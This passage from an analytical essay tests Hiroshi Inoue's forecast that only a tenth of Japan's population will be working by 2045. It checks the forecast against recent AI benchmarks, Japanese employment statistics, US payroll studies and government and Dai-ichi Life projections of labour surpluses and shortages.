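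Ghost work is harder to reconcile with a future of few jobs. The 2026 slides quote a forecast from Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's book *Ghost Work* that 60% of today's jobs worldwide will probably have become some form of ghost work by 2055. In Japan, which had 63.39 million workers in 2016, 60% would be about 38 million people. Inoue can hold both views only if he considers most ghost work too occasional and badly paid to count as employment.

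### Does he still expect one in ten?

Inoue neither repeated nor withdrew the one-in-ten figure in the 2024 interview, the 2025 essay or the 2026 presentation. One of the 2026 slides cites the 2015 article, but only as the source of a figure about Frey and Osborne's study. On other slides, he urges people to stop asking whether work will disappear and to ask how far employment will fall, in each occupation and nationwide, but he gives no number for the fall.

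He comes closest in his picture of 2050, in which a small minority do creative, managerial or hospitality work while most people build their lives around hobbies, housework, raising children and play. The study group had chosen 2050 as its theme, so he was not postponing his forecast from 2045. A "small minority" could mean a tenth of the population or a twentieth.

He is still confident that such a society could be prosperous. In his 2025 paper, he recommends a basic income and measures to stimulate demand, although in 2016 he doubted that stimulating demand would bring jobs back. The two positions are compatible because people without wages need money to buy what the machines produce, even if their spending creates no jobs. Ministry staff gave their May 2026 summary of his talk the heading "a society with few jobs but rich", and noted the need for further discussion of whether people would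 be rich in spirit as well as in goods.

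## How does the forecast stand at the end of 2026?

Inoue's date for general-purpose AI looks realistic and may even be too late, but the fall in employment he predicted has not started in Japan. In October 2026, more people were at work there than at any time since comparable records began in 1953. He expected most of the losses to come after general-purpose AI arrived, so this does not refute his employment forecast. But jobs would have to disappear extremely fast for only a tenth of the population to be working by 2045.

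### How close is AI to his definition?

In April 2026, Inoue defined general-purpose AI to officials as AI that can do most of what an average worker can do on a computer. Current models cover the range of tasks this requires. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI offers the same two models for professional documents, programming, web design and operating a computer.

It is harder to say whether the work is good enough. OpenAI says its models' professional output matches industry standards. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The result is relevant to Inoue's definition because the tasks were real. But Epoch employs researchers, and a model could fall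 short of them and still match an average office worker.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) set a much harder test in *GDPx*, on which the best model scored 12%. The test covers eleven fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) added newer models in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, and by late November GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead. The 12% is weak evidence against Inoue's date, because GDPx concentrates on specialist work that his definition leaves out.

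GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, would suit Inoue's definition better because it chooses fields by their share of the economy. Kan and colleagues consider it a mistake to choose fields this way, since they expect AI's impact to be concentrated in a few of them, but Inoue is asking about ordinary workers. According to a 2026 EconoTimes report, OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. The same report shows that GPT-6 Astra's score on one set of abstract puzzles rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the software around the model changed. An employer's results could depend just as heavily on how it connects a model to its files and systems.

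On this evidence, AI can probably do most of an average worker's computer tasks when someone sets up each task and checks the result. Nobody has yet shown that it can handle the whole workflow to an employer's standard without that help. Inoue's wording requires only that AI can do the tasks, so a generous judge could say that his general-purpose AI already exists. But his argument about jobs requires AI that can handle the whole workflow unaided, because a company that still has to set up and check each task still needs staff.

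The gap may not last long. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Office work is often badly specified, so progress there may be slower. The same month, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a far higher standard than Inoue's, which is matching an average worker. If these forecasters are roughly right, AI will meet his definition before 2030.

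### Robots are further behind

Takuya Hoshino (2026), an economist at Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, describes in *AIは誰の仕事を奪うのか* how robots pick goods in warehouses and work beside people in factories, while drones fly over farms. Care homes are introducing sensors that monitor residents and machines that help lift them. In the United States, driverless taxis carry passengers on public roads. Each of these machines does one kind of job, so none is a general-purpose robot in Inoue's sense. Hoshino expects companies to adopt AI-driven machines on a large scale only after 2030.

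Software for planning a robot's actions is improving faster. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75 on a trial version of a test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the physical world. This removes one obstacle, but robots also need hands that can do a task such as folding shirts all day without supervision. Inoue's guess that general-purpose robots will arrive in the 2030s remains plausible, though little in current workplaces confirms it.

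### Japan has more people in work than ever

Japan's Statistics Bureau counted 69.00 million people in work in October 2026, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *就業者6900万人、1953年以降で最多 10月の完全失業率は2.4％で前月と同じ* (2026). That was 350,000 more than a year earlier, even though the population aged 15 and over had shrunk by 170,000. The unemployment rate was 2.4%. Employers had 119 openings for every 100 job seekers, as Xinhua reports in *Japan's jobless rate unchanged at 2.4 pct in Oct* (2026).

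About 56% of the population now works, up from about half in 2016. More women and older people took jobs, which has outweighed any losses to AI so far. Inoue was not alone in missing the rise, since even the economy ministry's optimistic scenario from 2016 showed employment falling by 2030.

The details of the monthly figures are less impressive. In July, the Statistics Bureau (2026) reported in *統計メールニュース No.1894* that employment was no higher than a year before. Companies added 580,000 employees, excluding executives, in the year to October, but 410,000 of them were in non-regular jobs such as part-time and contract work. However, job openings in information and communications rose by 15.5%, more than in any other sector, although AI can do much of that industry's work.

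The unemployment rate is also a poor test of Inoue's forecast, because it excludes people who have given up looking for work. The number of people in work is a better test, but the Bureau counts anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week. Someone who spends a morning labelling images for an AI company and finds no other work that week counts as employed. Official employment could therefore stay well above a tenth of the population in a society that Inoue would regard as having almost no jobs.

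### Younger workers in the United States

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used records from the payroll company ADP. They grouped occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment by age group from late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

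In the August 2025 version, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed, after the researchers allowed for changes affecting everyone at the same firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations stayed steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate work rather than to help them do it.

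Allowing for firm-wide changes answers the objection that technology companies were cutting back anyway. But firms may have cut junior hiring in particular for other reasons, such as having taken on too many beginners during the pandemic. The finding fits Inoue's expectation that office work would shrink first, but it covers only one age group in one country, and a relative fall of 13% over nearly three years is far smaller than the collapse he predicted.

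Japan's totals show no comparable sign. Employment among people aged 25 to 34 rose by 140,000 in the year to October, and unemployment in that group fell. These figures don't separate occupations by exposure to AI, so they could hide a smaller version of the American pattern.

### Productivity is still an open test

In 2018, Inoue predicted that AI would show up in national productivity statistics around 2030, or in 2025 at the earliest. At the end of 2026, only the 2025 date has passed.

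Studies of individual workplaces do find productivity gains. Hiroaki Miyamoto (2026), an economist at Hitotsubashi University, summarises several in *AI が進展すると人は仕事を失うのか*. Call-centre staff with an AI assistant handled about 15% more enquiries an hour. In an experiment with 453 professionals, those using ChatGPT finished writing tasks in about 40% less time and produced better work. Tokyo taxi drivers with an AI tool that suggested where to find passengers spent 7% less time driving empty. The least experienced workers usually gained most, which makes the job losses among young American workers more puzzling. One explanation is that AI helps beginners who already have a job while reducing the number an employer wants to hire.

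National productivity figures take longer to show any effect of AI. The Japanese series in Kyoji Fukao's *AI・ロボット技術の進展と2040年産業構造の推計* (2025) ends in 2020, before ChatGPT was released. Fukao, who heads the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry, points out that British inventions of the late eighteenth century did not raise productivity until the nineteenth.

A rise would not settle the matter by itself either, because much of it could come from ordinary investment instead of AI. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (2026), in *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について*, projects real labour productivity growth of 2.3% a year if companies invest heavily and 1.2% if they don't.

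### The pace that one in ten requires

The official projection is that Japan's population will shrink by about 0.6% a year, to roughly 109 million in 2045. For employment to fall from 69 million to a tenth of that population, or 10.9 million, it would have to drop by about 9% every year for 19 years. The first year alone would remove more than six million jobs. If everyone who lost one kept looking for work, unemployment would reach about 11%, twice the record of 5.5% from July 2009.

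The longer employment holds up, the steeper the fall must be. These calculations assume that it stays at 69 million until the decline begins:

| Decline begins | Required fall per year | In work in 2035 | In work in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 9% | 29 million | 18 million |
| 2030 | 12% | 37 million | 20 million |
| 2035 | 17% | 69 million | 27 million |

Employment could, in theory, start falling late and then drop suddenly. In a model by Miyamoto and Noritaka Kudoh, little happens until machines can replace people easily enough, and then job losses and wage cuts spread quickly. They see signs in American data that this threshold has been falling. Today's low unemployment is therefore weak evidence about the 2030s. But Miyamoto also finds little clear evidence that technical progress has ever raised unemployment permanently, and the model gives no reason to expect a fall as deep as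 the one Inoue forecasts.

### Will there be too few workers or too few jobs?

Japan's workforce is ageing and shrinking, so AI could take over a great deal of work before it put anyone out of a job. The economy ministry expects 63.03 million people to be in work in 2040, down from 67.06 million in 2022, a fall of about 0.3% a year. It expects no large overall shortage of workers, because AI, robots and better-trained workers will do the work of about two million people.

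The 63 million figure offers limited reassurance because the ministry calculated the supply of workers from the population projection and expected employment rates, so AI has almost no influence on the total. The figures also assume that companies meet a joint government and industry target of 200 trillion yen of domestic investment a year by 2040, and that the economy grows by 1.7% a year after inflation.

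AI has more influence on which workers employers will want. The ministry drew on research by Fukao and colleagues, who asked Japanese scientists and engineers in autumn 2024 what level AI and robots would reach in 53 skills, abilities and features of work. They scored each occupation as follows:

r = Σ mⱼ d(sⱼ − mⱼ) / Σ mⱼ

Here mⱼ is the level of skill j that the job requires and sⱼ is the level that machines reach. The function d is close to 1 when the machine is clearly good enough and close to 0 when it clearly isn't. The score r is therefore roughly the share of a job's requirements that machines can meet, weighted toward the more demanding skills.

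General clerks scored 0.52 in 2024, 0.82 in 2030 and 0.99 in 2040. Even researchers, who had the lowest score in 2024, reached 0.70 by 2040. These experts' view of the technology was fairly close to Inoue's. But only 13 of them gave usable answers, and they answered before the agents of 2025 and 2026 existed.

Fukao then assumed that companies install a technology eight years after it becomes profitable for a firm of about 500 people, so workplaces in 2040 depend on what is profitable in 2032. With Inoue's fifteen-year lag, workplaces in 2045 would depend on the scores for 2030, when the score for researchers is only 0.32. The experts' scores combined with Inoue's lag don't produce a loss of nine-tenths of work by 2045.

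The ministry estimates that employers will want 10.39 million clerical workers in 2040, while 14.76 million people will seek such work, a surplus of 4.37 million. It also projects shortages of 3.39 million people who can put AI and robots to use and 2.60 million workers in factories, construction, services and similar jobs. If AI advances faster, demand for clerical workers falls to 6.8 million, and the surplus would grow to about eight million if supply stayed the same.

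Hoshino looks further ahead and lets AI replace more work. He assumes that software can eventually replace 25% of labour and physical AI, meaning robots and other machines controlled by AI, another 15%, and that companies reach both limits by 2050. His estimates, in millions of workers, compare supply with demand:

| Year | No wider use of AI | Software only | Software and physical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
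| 2030 | 1.8 short | 1.1 surplus | 1.7 surplus |
| 2040 | 8.1 short | 2.3 surplus | 7.5 surplus |
| 2050 | 15.7 short | 2.7 surplus | 13.4 surplus |

In the last row, replacing 40% of labour moves the balance by 29.1 million workers, so total demand without AI must be about 73 million. Because the workforce is shrinking, AI could replace about a fifth of that demand just by filling the labour shortage. If it replaced 40%, there would still be work for about 44 million people, four times the 11 million in Inoue's tenth. To reach Inoue's figure, AI would have to replace about 85%.

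Hoshino's surplus would still leave nearly a quarter of the about 57 million people available for work unemployed if the surplus workers found no other jobs. His calculation may exaggerate the problem because it leaves out any new jobs that AI creates. It may also understate the problem because the 40% is his own assumption, based on studies of technology that is already out of date.

These totals also combine shortages in some occupations with surpluses in others. In 2018 Inoue rejected the view that AI would arrive just in time to fill Japan's vacancies. Hoshino expects that with software alone, some occupations will have 8.2 million surplus workers in 2050 and others will have 5.5 million vacancies. Clerks make up about half the surplus, while the vacancies are for care workers, cooks, farm workers and drivers. An accounts clerk in Tokyo may be unwilling or unable to become a care worker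 in Hokkaido. Miyamoto adds that Japanese workers have unusual difficulty finding work again after leaving a job, which makes each displacement more harmful.

Retraining and higher pay could help a lot in that case, because there are jobs for workers to move into. They could help much less once physical AI spreads, because Hoshino's estimated surplus of workers then grows to 15.3 million while vacancies shrink to 1.9 million. That is close to the situation Inoue described in 2016, in which displaced workers would have nowhere to go. Most of the remaining vacancies are in care and other personal services, partly because Hoshino scored physical contact with people as difficult to automate. He thinks a severe shortage might persuade the public to accept machines in those jobs too.
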